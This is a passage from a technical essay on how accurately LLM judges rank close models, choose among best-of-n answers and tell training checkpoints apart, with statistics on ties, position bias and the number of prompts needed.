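The choice of reference can reverse the order of two models. Arena voters put Gemini 1.5 Flash 70 points ahead of Yi-1.5-34B, which on the Arena's scale means winning about 60% of votes. With Llama 2 70B as the reference, Yi came out half a point ahead. With GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, Gemini led by 6 points, and averaged over all three references, its lead was 2.6 points. Averaging helped here, but there is little evidence that it helps in general. The −0.429 for Llama 2 comes from seven pairs, and using three references takes three times as many judgments as using one.

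Xu and colleagues therefore tested mixed references on AlpacaEval, drawing one reference at random for each prompt so that the number of comparisons stayed the same. For pairs less than 2 points apart, τ was between 0.04 and 0.08 for every mix. Single references also did poorly on these close pairs. When 20 single references were grouped by strength, the average τ for each group was 0.71 to 0.75 over all pairs, but −0.01 to 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart.

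A reference can fail because it is too strong, like the o3 anchor described earlier, so that both models lose to it on most prompts. It can also fail because it is nearly the same as one of the models, for instance when the two come from the same base, and the judge may then have no good grounds for choosing between their answers.

The problem also occurs with human votes. Xu and colleagues took human votes from the Arena, kept only the battles against one reference model, and ranked the other models by win rate. The τ between these rankings and the full Arena ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reference. It was lowest with GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's default reference, which ordered the strongest quarter of models well and the rest poorly. With human votes, the best reference was usually about as strong as the models under test, but with an automated judge the weakest references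 often did best, and the researchers found no clear rule for choosing one.

### Testing the inference

A team might conclude from the table that judges are specially bad at telling similar models apart. The error model from the previous section offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the judge's score for one model leads its score for another by g points. If quality and error are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the true gap then has a mean of r²·g and a standard deviation of √2·r·σ_E. The chance that the leader is truly better is

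P(leader is better) = Φ(r·g / (√2·σ_E))

This chance approaches 50% as g shrinks for any judge that makes errors. Every imperfect proxy therefore has a τ near zero on nearly tied pairs, so a low τ there does not indicate a particular weakness. It is more useful to measure how quickly τ recovers as g grows.

One can estimate the expected curve from the overall τ. The 20 reference models whose win rates Xu and colleagues list have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores of all the models are spread similarly, the overall τ implies an error of about 2.4 points for the length-corrected AlpacaEval and 3.3 points for the uncorrected one. Averaging the formula over all pairs within each margin gives these predictions:

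| Margin (points) | Corrected, measured | Corrected, predicted | Uncorrected, measured | Uncorrected, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A rough calculation suggests that an error of constant size explains essentially all of the drop in agreement for the length-corrected version. The uncorrected version did better on close pairs than the constant-error model predicts. Neither result requires the judge to make larger errors on close pairs.

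#### How many pairs there are

Some cells of Xu and colleagues' table rest on very few pairs. MixEval-Hard's τ below a margin of 0.3 points was exactly −1, meaning that it got every pair wrong, which is unlikely with more than a handful of pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are more reliable. Forty-six models make 1,035 pairs, and with the spread assumed above, about 100 of them would be less than 2 points apart. If these pairs were independent, τ would have a standard error of about 0.1. The true uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in many pairs, but chance can't explain a fall from 0.869 to 0.196.

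Machine translation offers far more data. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues used 6,530 pairs of translation systems with human ratings to calculate how often a metric agreed with people at each size of score gap, with 300 pairs behind each estimate. For both metrics described here, agreement starts near chance and rises as the gap grows. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, agreed with people about 60% of the time at a gap of 0.8 points, 70% at 1.4 and 80% at 2.3, but never reached 90%. CometKiwi, a trained metric, reached 90% at a gap of 0.85 points on its own scale.

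#### Noise in the human ranking

People's rankings contain errors too, and these matter most when two models are close. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 documents from their human ratings and found that the τ between rankings from two samples was only about 0.80 to 0.85.

If the human ranking is wrong on a share ε of pairs, independently of the judge's mistakes, the measured τ is the true τ multiplied by (1 − 2ε). With errors on 20% of close pairs, a true τ of 0.33 would be measured as 0.20. Human error could explain the entire fall in AlpacaEval's τ only if the Arena ranked 39% of these pairs wrongly. That seems far too high, particularly because two models with similar AlpacaEval scores can be far apart in the Arena.

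Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much noise in human labels adds to a metric's measured error. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, the metric BERTScore disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs. They attributed 8.6 percentage points to the metric's bias, 1.3 to chance variation in its scores, and only 0.3 to noise in the human labels. Label noise adds so little because people tend to be unsure about the same pairs on which the metric is close to guessing, and a guess is equally likely to match a wrong label as a right one.

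But those figures are averages over all pairs. When two systems are close, Wei and Jia found that a metric can be right more often than a small sample of human ratings. Human ratings are correct on average but vary a lot, so a metric that varies little may be more accurate if its bias is small. They calculated that ranking very similar systems reliably would take a prohibitively large number of human judgments. Some of the disagreements counted against a judge on close pairs may therefore be human mistakes.

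#### Choosing pairs by the human gap

Xu and colleagues chose pairs by the gap in the proxy's own scores. A developer sees this same gap, but choosing by it also includes pairs that look close only because the proxy mis-scored one of the models. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the gap in Arena ratings. They also excluded pairs whose 95% confidence intervals in the Arena overlapped, so that the human order was reasonably certain.

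They tested 12 judge models on 18 systems, and agreement still fell sharply for almost all combinations of judge and prompts when models scored close together. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, τ dropped by about 0.25 for pairs around 40 Arena points apart. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, which is a small but real preference. Only about eight of the 153 possible pairs are at the narrowest margin, so the lower end of their curves is uncertain. Still, neither the way pairs were chosen nor noise in the human ranking seems to explain the drop.

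The choice between score gap and true gap matters more for checkpoints. In the previous section's example, where the judge's error is 2 points, a model that scores one point higher than another company's model is better 64% of the time, about as often as the judge is right when the true gap is one point. Between two checkpoints, the one that scores a point higher is better only 53% of the time if the errors are independent, and 76% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.9. A developer therefore cannot use a table based on different companies' models to interpret a two-point lead within a run.

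### How much people agree on close pairs

Agreement on single answers also depends on how far apart the two models' win rates are. In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human votes about 70% of the time for the closest pairs of models and nearly 100% of the time for the most different pairs.

This range excludes ties, and a comparison counted as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4 did this most often when the models were similar. It gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, a far weaker model, but only 67.5% of the time for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1. Across all pairs of models, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included.

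Two people agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. These numbers understate how predictable human votes are. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. A better ceiling for a judge is the agreement between a single voter and the majority, which was 90% when ties were excluded.

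Zheng and colleagues reported human–human agreement only as an overall figure, not by the gap between models. People probably also agree less when models are close, so some of the fall to 70% may come from answers about which reasonable readers differ. The study doesn't show how much of the fall is due to judge error. A team that collects reference labels for its own checkpoints can measure this by having at least two people rate the same answers.

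### Versions from one team

The language models in these studies are all separate products, not checkpoints of one run. Gao and colleagues note that developers widely use such evaluators to compare checkpoints fine-tuned from one base model, but didn't test that case. The best evidence that agreement differs for related versions comes from Kocmi and colleagues. Some of their pairs consisted of a baseline translation system and an improved version from the same team, while others came from unrelated teams. When one system led by 2 BLEU points, BLEU agreed with people about 90% of the time for related versions and about 55% of the time for unrelated systems.

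Shared errors would produce this pattern. Two unrelated systems may choose different but equally good wordings, and BLEU penalizes whichever differs more from the human translation. An updated system tends to keep its predecessor's wording, so this error largely cancels when the two are compared. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that people also find related versions easier to compare, because they don't have to weigh one style against another. CometKiwi was about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, which suggests that a metric with less of this error gains less when it cancels.

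This result is a reason not to apply AlpacaEval's 60% directly to checkpoints, since the true figure could well be higher. However, the later version in each related pair was meant to be an improvement. If most of them were, a metric that usually favors the newer version would score well without being very sensitive. Successive checkpoints in a run don't reliably improve, especially late in training. BLEU is also a much simpler measure than a judge, and a judge's errors may not cancel in the same way.

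### Swapping the judge

When no human labels are available, a common check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026) tested this check in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, with their hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Five judges re-judged 4,000 Arena battles among nine models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim expected the median rank correlation (τ) between the judges' rankings and the human ranking to exceed 0.8. It was 0.67, with individual judges ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

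Two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with voters most, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, though the answer voters prefer is not always the correct one. GPT-6 Luna agreed with voters least, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Nine models make only 36 pairs, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.89 amounts to four pairs.

Han and Kim then looked at the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes gave a statistically significant winner.

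| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions matching people |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

A second judge helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and it left most pairs undecided. The two good judges each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so comparing their verdicts could not reveal it. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena's own team of battles on which 12 judges voted unanimously. The human voter agreed with the judges in only 60.6% of those battles. A single human vote is noisy, so this doesn't prove the judges were wrong in the rest, but agreement among judges is poor evidence that they agree with people.

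Using more battles did not make the weaker judges reliable. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles per pair of models and checked whether a judge picked the human winner in at least 95% of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite met that threshold with only 25 battles on 22 of the 23 pairs. Sonnet missed it at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge favored the wrong model or hardly favored either.

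Some of these errors would matter less within a single run. Opus scored Anthropic's models about 10 percentage points higher than voters did and Mistral's about 16 points lower. Such a preference distorts a ranking of different companies' models, but it would shift the scores of a team's own checkpoints by mostly the same amount. A judge that ranks different models poorly could therefore still order checkpoints fairly well, just as one that ranks different models very well could fail to. The study covers few models, and the researchers dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, but it shows that a high correlation for one judge is little evidence that another judge will have one.

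### Errors that a ranking forgives

Han and Kim cite a more reassuring view of close pairs from Brocai and Becker (2026), who argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that judges make most of their errors on close pairs and that these errors do little damage to the overall ranking. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ| when the items differ in strength by Δ. Reversing the verdict on a close pair therefore hardly changes how well a ranking fits the data, and the effect grows with the gap in strength.

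In a simulation, all the judges agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges that erred mainly on pairs of models with close scores recovered the human ranking much better than judges that erred on pairs with scores far apart.

They then had six small models rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, and compared the rankings with teachers' and graders' ratings. In all 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the judge was more consistent on distant pairs than on close ones. On the school texts, for example, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Across the 12 combinations, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.90), while the correlation for close pairs was 0.25 and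 not statistically significant.

Gemma-3-4B was the extreme case, consistent only 9% of the time on the closest quarter of the school texts. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as that of the much more consistent GPT-5.4-nano. It could separate the easy texts from the hard ones but, as Brocai and Becker note, could not rank those in the middle. They add that close pairs will matter more when people compare leading models of similar ability.

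Someone choosing a checkpoint may have only close pairs to compare. Suppose a validation set contains one model from each of 16 companies and four checkpoints of one run. Only six of the 190 pairs are between checkpoints. If a judge orders the four checkpoints exactly backwards and gets every other pair right, Kendall's τ is still high, at (184 − 6)/190 = 0.94, but a team relying on that judge would choose its worst checkpoint.

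Brocai and Becker's point still partly holds, because confusing two nearly equal checkpoints loses little quality. If two candidates are a true distance d apart, the expected loss from trusting the judge is d times the chance that it ranks them in the wrong order. For independent errors of 2 points, this loss peaks at about 0.5 points when the candidates are 2.1 points apart, and shrinks towards zero for smaller and larger gaps. Half a point is negligible among models that range over 40 points, but in a run whose checkpoints have a standard deviation of half a point, it is as large as the typical difference the team hoped to exploit.

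The small-margin τ also measures how much a judge helps in choosing between two candidates. If their true quality differs by d, a random pick loses d/2 on average compared with always picking the better one. A judge that is right with probability p loses d·(1 − p) on average, so it recovers a share 2p − 1 of the possible gain over a random pick, and 2p − 1 is also the expected τ for that pair. With AlpacaEval's τ of 0.196, a team choosing between two models less than 2 points apart would recover about 20% of that gain, or somewhat more if the mistakes fall mainly on the smallest true gaps. A developer who makes many such choices will still tend to make progress, but will keep the worse version about four times in ten.

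## How well judges choose among several answers to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the one the user sees. The answers are similar to each other, as checkpoints from one training run are, but researchers can observe thousands of these choices instead of one per run. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), Landesberg measured how much a judge helps with this task.

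The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. A judge scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and a stored reference label stood for the answer's true quality. Across all 20,000 answers, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.47. When the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was picked, recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 23.2%). The judge's pick was the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected for a random pick.

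*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe the same set of answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

### The prompt average and the remainder

Most models can name the capital of France and many struggle with an obscure legal question, so the judge's scores and the reference labels both tend to be high on the first prompt and low on the second. This agreement raises the correlation between them, but it doesn't help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt.

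To separate the two kinds of agreement, let Sₓᵢ be the judge's score for answer i to prompt x, and Yₓᵢ the reference label. Each splits into an average over the prompt's answers and a remainder:

Sₓᵢ = S̄ₓ + sₓᵢ

Yₓᵢ = Ȳₓ + yₓᵢ

The judge's choice between answers 1 and 2 depends on the difference in their scores, Sₓ₁ − Sₓ₂. Both scores include the same prompt average, which cancels and leaves only the difference in remainders, sₓ₁ − sₓ₂. The correlation between the remainders s and y is the within-prompt correlation, which was 0.27 in Landesberg's data.

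An invented example shows how much the two correlations can differ. Two answers to an easy prompt have labels of 92 and 90, and the judge gives them 90 and 95. Two answers to a hard prompt have labels of 42 and 40, and the judge gives them 45 and 50. The correlation between labels and judge scores across all four answers is 0.99, yet the judge gives the worse answer the higher score on both prompts.

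In the real data, prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is therefore a weighted sum:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within = 0.77 · r_between + 0.22 · r_within

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the remainder contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The overall correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge's remainders had been pure noise, and only 0.63 if they had matched the labels perfectly.

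Under the normal model described earlier, recovery equals the correlation within the pool, so it would be 27% here. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to scores that aren't normally distributed.

### Adding obviously bad answers

Landesberg also had a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be confusing and unhelpful. Adding it changed every measure:

| Answers included | Overall r | Correct order when scores differ | Recovery |
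|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and the unhelpful one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge's scores for the four similar answers were the same in both rows. The judge put a similar answer ahead of the unhelpful one 98.2% of the time, and these easy verdicts raised the average. Only four of the ten pairs per prompt include the unhelpful answer, but they made up about two thirds of the verdicts because most of the other pairs were tied and didn't count. Landesberg could raise the overall correlation as high as 0.89 by varying the share of easy pairs.

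Recovery also rose, because a random pick now has a one-in-five chance of being terrible, and avoiding a terrible answer accounts for most of the possible gain. A recovery figure therefore applies only to pools like the one it was measured on. Including a broken checkpoint in a test of a judge will inflate the result for the same reason.

### Ties and coarse scores

The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. In 66.5% of the pairs of similar answers, it gave both answers the same score. With those ties broken at random, the judge orders about 56% of all pairs correctly. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the judge could at best rule out weaker answers and leave the final choice to chance.

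In a simulation with the judge's noise held fixed, limiting the scores to 20 levels only reduced recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%. Ten levels gave 51.1% and five gave 40.8%. This suggests that the number of grades is a small part of the problem, and that the larger part is the judge's tendency to give similar answers the same grade. Landesberg, however, considers the 20 grades a meaningful bottleneck.

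When the judge scored each answer five times and the scores were averaged, ties for the top score fell from 99% to 29% of prompts. Accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so most of the ties were broken little better than by chance. Rescoring only the two leading answers when their scores were close gave most of this benefit with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't help much either, because it can raise the overall correlation considerably while leaving the chosen answers almost the same. Landesberg and Narayan's method fits a rising curve that converts a judge's scores into predicted labels. The curve can make average scores more accurate, but it never moves a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. When Landesberg applied it to five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery fell by 0.3 points. A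 version that also used the length of the answer raised the correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but it ordered untied answers less accurately.

#### How many grades judges can use

A judge may distinguish fewer levels of quality than its scale offers. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering over meeting records, cites a 2024 result from the benchmark ELITR-Bench. GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, but its grades formed only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10) when compared with human scores. The 2026 study therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. A three-grade scale may be sensible for marking answers one at a time, but it would create even more ties when choosing among similar answers.

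Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges and 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average judge and the average student was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. This measure is an intraclass correlation, which also falls when a judge scores consistently higher or lower than people. The ranking of the scales varied by task, and 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench questions. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many grades a judge can tell apart. The results are only weak evidence that a particular scale would improve selection.

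*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges more directly on near-identical texts. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits such as extending a result from one basin to all basins. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. With thresholds set so that about 94.5% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged, the judges changed their verdict for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A score can move without crossing a threshold, so the judges may have detected more of these edits than this figure shows. Still, a judge that misses small but real changes will give many similar answers the same grade.

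### Comparing answers in pairs

If a judge gives two answers the same score, one remedy is to show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg's prompt for this told the judge to declare a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. On matched pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. By the formula from the previous section, that is like going from 61% to 81% correct choices, if each pair is weighted by how much its answers differ.

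The gain did not hold up in every test with four answers:

| Test | Recovery, answers scored singly | Recovery, answers compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two, matched pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some comparisons missing (3,741 prompts) | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all six comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, all six comparisons, GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% |

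In the second test, almost no prompt had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. In the last two tests, which were stricter, the judge either scored four answers in four calls or compared all six pairs in six calls. The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens as the scoring. When Landesberg kept only four comparisons per prompt to match the number of scoring calls, recovery was 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5, both still lower than with single scoring.

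These strict tests are small. With both judges, four comparisons seemed to work better than six, but this is more likely chance than a real effect. Six calls cover each pair in only one order, so position bias remained in the verdicts, and correcting for it would double the calls again. Pairwise judging is worth trying where single scores produce many ties, but a team should measure recovery on its own candidates before adopting it.

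A team could instead buy expensive labels only for the prompts on which the judge is unsure. The gap between the two highest scores did little to identify those prompts because it was nearly always zero. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score worked better. When the budget covered a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with wide intervals captured 26% of the possible benefit over labeling at random, compared with 5% for choosing by score gap.

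### Five judges

Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The all-pairs column in this table is calculated from the two columns before it, with ties broken by a coin flip.

| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Correct when untied | Correct over all pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
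| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation, and recovery was within about 6 points of the within-prompt correlation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate when they gave two answers different scores, but GPT-5.2 recovered more because it tied answers far less often. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may separate similar answers better.

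#### Where the reference labels came from

GPT-5.2 may lead partly because the stored labels are very probably scores from GPT-5. The labels were GPT-5 scores in the earlier study by Landesberg and Narayan, which used the same number of Arena prompts and the same five types of answer. Landesberg calls the stored labels proxies for true quality without naming their source, though one remark in an appendix implies that humans made them.

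If so, the test measured how well GPT-5.2 agrees with a closely related model, and any shared preference or mistake counted as accuracy. Judges often share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine judges lost about three quarters of its nominal independence because the models made the same mistakes on the same items. Random variation in GPT-5's scores would lower the correlation for all five judges, but shared mistakes would favor GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.70 is therefore better evidence of agreement with GPT-5 than of agreement with people. GPT-5's own 79.8% in the strict pairwise test may similarly reflect its agreement with itself.

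The identity of the main judge is also uncertain. An appendix identifies it as GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with a recovery of 21.0%. In a side test against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the earlier study, had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, nearly the same as the main judge's, but its recovery was only 2%.

Labels for mathematics problems with right and wrong answers don't depend on anyone's taste. On 512 such problems, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. The two correlations were closer than in the main study because only 30% of the variance in the labels was between prompts, so shared difficulty could add less to the overall correlation. On RewardBench 2, another collection with four answers per prompt, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. Selection can therefore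 be weak even when the labels don't come from a model, but the 21% recovery in the main study doesn't apply to judges in general.

### Several answers from one model

In the usual form of best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one model with the same instructions. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.29 within prompts, and the judge scored both answers the same in 69.4% of pairs. It picked the best answer 27.4% of the time and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain.

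With 24 prompts, the share of correct picks has a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. The pilot is therefore too small to distinguish a useless judge from a moderately useful one. Its labels also came from a model again.

### From answers to checkpoints

Prompt difficulty also cancels out when a team scores several checkpoints on the same prompts, so a high correlation across all prompts and answers is as little help in choosing a checkpoint as it is in choosing an answer.

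But a checkpoint's score averages many remainders, while choosing an answer depends on only one per candidate. Averaging reduces random errors, and a tie on one prompt does little harm if the judge scores the candidates differently on others. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, GPT-4.1-nano's average scores over 500 to 5,000 prompts ordered 90.9% of pairs of response types the same way as GPT-5's averages did. Four of the ten pairs involve the unhelpful responses. If the judge got all of those right, it was right about 85% of the time on the other six, far above the 56% for single answers in Landesberg's main test. In one of those six pairs, both types come from the same model with the same instructions, so there is no real difference to find. The remaining types may still differ more than neighboring checkpoints do, and averaging cannot remove a consistent preference for one candidate's style.

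The within-prompt correlation also doesn't directly measure how well a judge can choose between checkpoints. An answer can be better than its rivals because its model is usually better or because this attempt happened to turn out well. Two answers from the same model with the same instructions differ only by the luck of the attempt, and a judge that detects this difference has a higher within-prompt correlation. Over many prompts that luck averages out, leaving the typical difference between the checkpoints. Landesberg's study is therefore a close parallel to checkpoint selection, but a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 could order the checkpoints of a run better or worse than that number suggests.

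## How many prompts it takes to tell two checkpoints apart

Suppose a team uses a judge to score two checkpoints from one run, and the later one scores one point higher. If the team repeated the evaluation, the gap would change. The team might draw different prompts. The checkpoints might give different answers to the same prompts, because language models generate text partly at random. The judge might score the same answers differently the second time and, when comparing answers in pairs, might favor whichever it reads first. The gap might also have been different if the team had saved the model a few hundred steps earlier or later, when its score was slightly higher or lower.

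The first three sources fit into one formula. Let N be the number of prompts, K the number of answers each checkpoint writes to every prompt, and R the number of times the judge scores each answer. If the sources are independent, the variance of the measured gap is

Var(gap) = σ_P²/N + σ_A²/(N·K) + σ_J²/(N·K·R)

Here σ_P² is the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt, σ_A² is the variance from randomness in the answers, and σ_J² is the variance from the judge's inconsistency. All three terms shrink as N grows, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error. Extra answers per prompt reduce the last two terms, and extra judgments reduce only the last.

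### Using the same prompts for both checkpoints

The formula assumes that both checkpoints answer the same prompts, so that differences in difficulty cancel. A paired test works with the difference in score on each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of s and the true gap is d, the number of prompts needed is

N ≈ 7.85 · (s/d)²

This gives the team an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, meaning that two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least as large no more than 5% of the time. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

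Suppose scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true gap between the two checkpoints' average scores is 1 point. If the team tests each checkpoint on different prompts, it needs about 6,280 prompts per checkpoint to detect the gap. If it tests both on the same prompts, it needs about 3,140 when the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, and about 630 when the correlation is 0.9.

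*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that, on many benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the variance of the paired difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's scores. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. Checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than the models in that study, so their correlation may be higher.

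The same paper gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% accuracy typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages the scores of many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging helps this much because, in a paired comparison, randomness in the answers usually outweighs the variation between problems.

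### The number of prompts for a pairwise judge

A judge that directly compares two checkpoints' answers is already making a paired comparison. Zhang and Fan (2026) used this design in *The Resolution Blind Spot* to audit ten versions of one model. To limit position bias, they showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the pair if the judge declared a tie or its verdict changed with the order. The paper gives a sample-size formula for this design.

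Let η be the share of indecisive pairs, so N prompts leave n = (1 − η)·N decisive ones. Let 0.5 + Δ be the true share of decisive pairs that the better checkpoint wins. The formula follows in four steps.

1. If the checkpoints were equally good, the measured share would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For a significant result, it has to exceed 0.5 by at least 1.96 · 0.5/√n.
2. With a true share of 0.5 + Δ, the measured share has a standard deviation of √(0.25 − Δ²)/√n.
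3. The measured share clears the threshold 80% of the time if the true share lies 0.842 of these standard deviations above it. This requires Δ = (0.5 · 1.96 + 0.842 · √(0.25 − Δ²))/√n.
4. Solving for n and dividing by 1 − η to allow for the discarded pairs gives

N ≈ 1/(1 − η) · ((0.5 · 1.96 + 0.842 · √(0.25 − Δ²))/Δ)²

If the true win rate is 55% and 20% of pairs are indecisive, the numerator in the large bracket is 1.399. Dividing it by 0.05 and squaring gives about 783 decisive pairs, or 978 prompts once indecisive pairs are included. The formula uses a normal approximation. Zhang and Fan's exact binomial calculation gives 983 prompts, or 1,966 judge calls.

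The 55% applies only to decisive pairs. Across all prompts, the better checkpoint wins 44% and loses 36%, and the other 20% are undecided. If the team counts each undecided pair as half a win, the win rate is 54%.

These are the exact numbers of prompts for other cases:

| True win rate on decisive pairs | No indecisive pairs | 10% indecisive | 20% indecisive | 30% indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
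| 65% | 90 | 100 | 113 | 129 |
| 60% | 199 | 222 | 249 | 285 |
| 55% | 786 | 874 | 983 | 1,123 |
| 53% | 2,189 | 2,433 | 2,737 | 3,128 |
| 52% | 4,927 | 5,475 | 6,159 | 7,039 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. The same formula gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually detect. If a team compares two checkpoints head to head on an existing benchmark's prompts and 20% of pairs are indecisive, the minimum detectable advantage is about 17 points with MT-Bench's 80 prompts, 7 points with Arena-Hard's 500 and 5.5 points with AlpacaEval's 805.

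#### Choosing takes fewer prompts than proving

A team that has to keep one of two checkpoints can keep the winner even if the result isn't significant. With a true win rate of 55% and 20% indecisive pairs, the better checkpoint comes out ahead about 80% of the time with 90 prompts and 95% of the time with 335. A test with 144 prompts has roughly a one-in-six chance of a significant result, but the better checkpoint comes out ahead about 86% of the time.

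Significance matters more when the team wants to replace a trusted default or report an improvement. "No significant difference" in a test with 144 prompts is very weak evidence that the checkpoints are equal.

Comparing more than two checkpoints takes more prompts. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and if the team divides the 5% error rate equally among them, the number of prompts needed rises from 983 to about 2,100. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, but a hundred questions about the same ten documents provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

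### Why order reversals become commoner as models converge

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-level verdict to separate a judge's preference between two answers from its preference for a position. Let q be the judge's preference for checkpoint A's answer and b its preference for the answer shown first. A's lead is q + b when its answer is shown first and q − b when it is shown second. The judge picks the same answer in both orders if q is larger than b in size, but if q is smaller, it picks the same position both times, so the verdict reverses when the answers are swapped.

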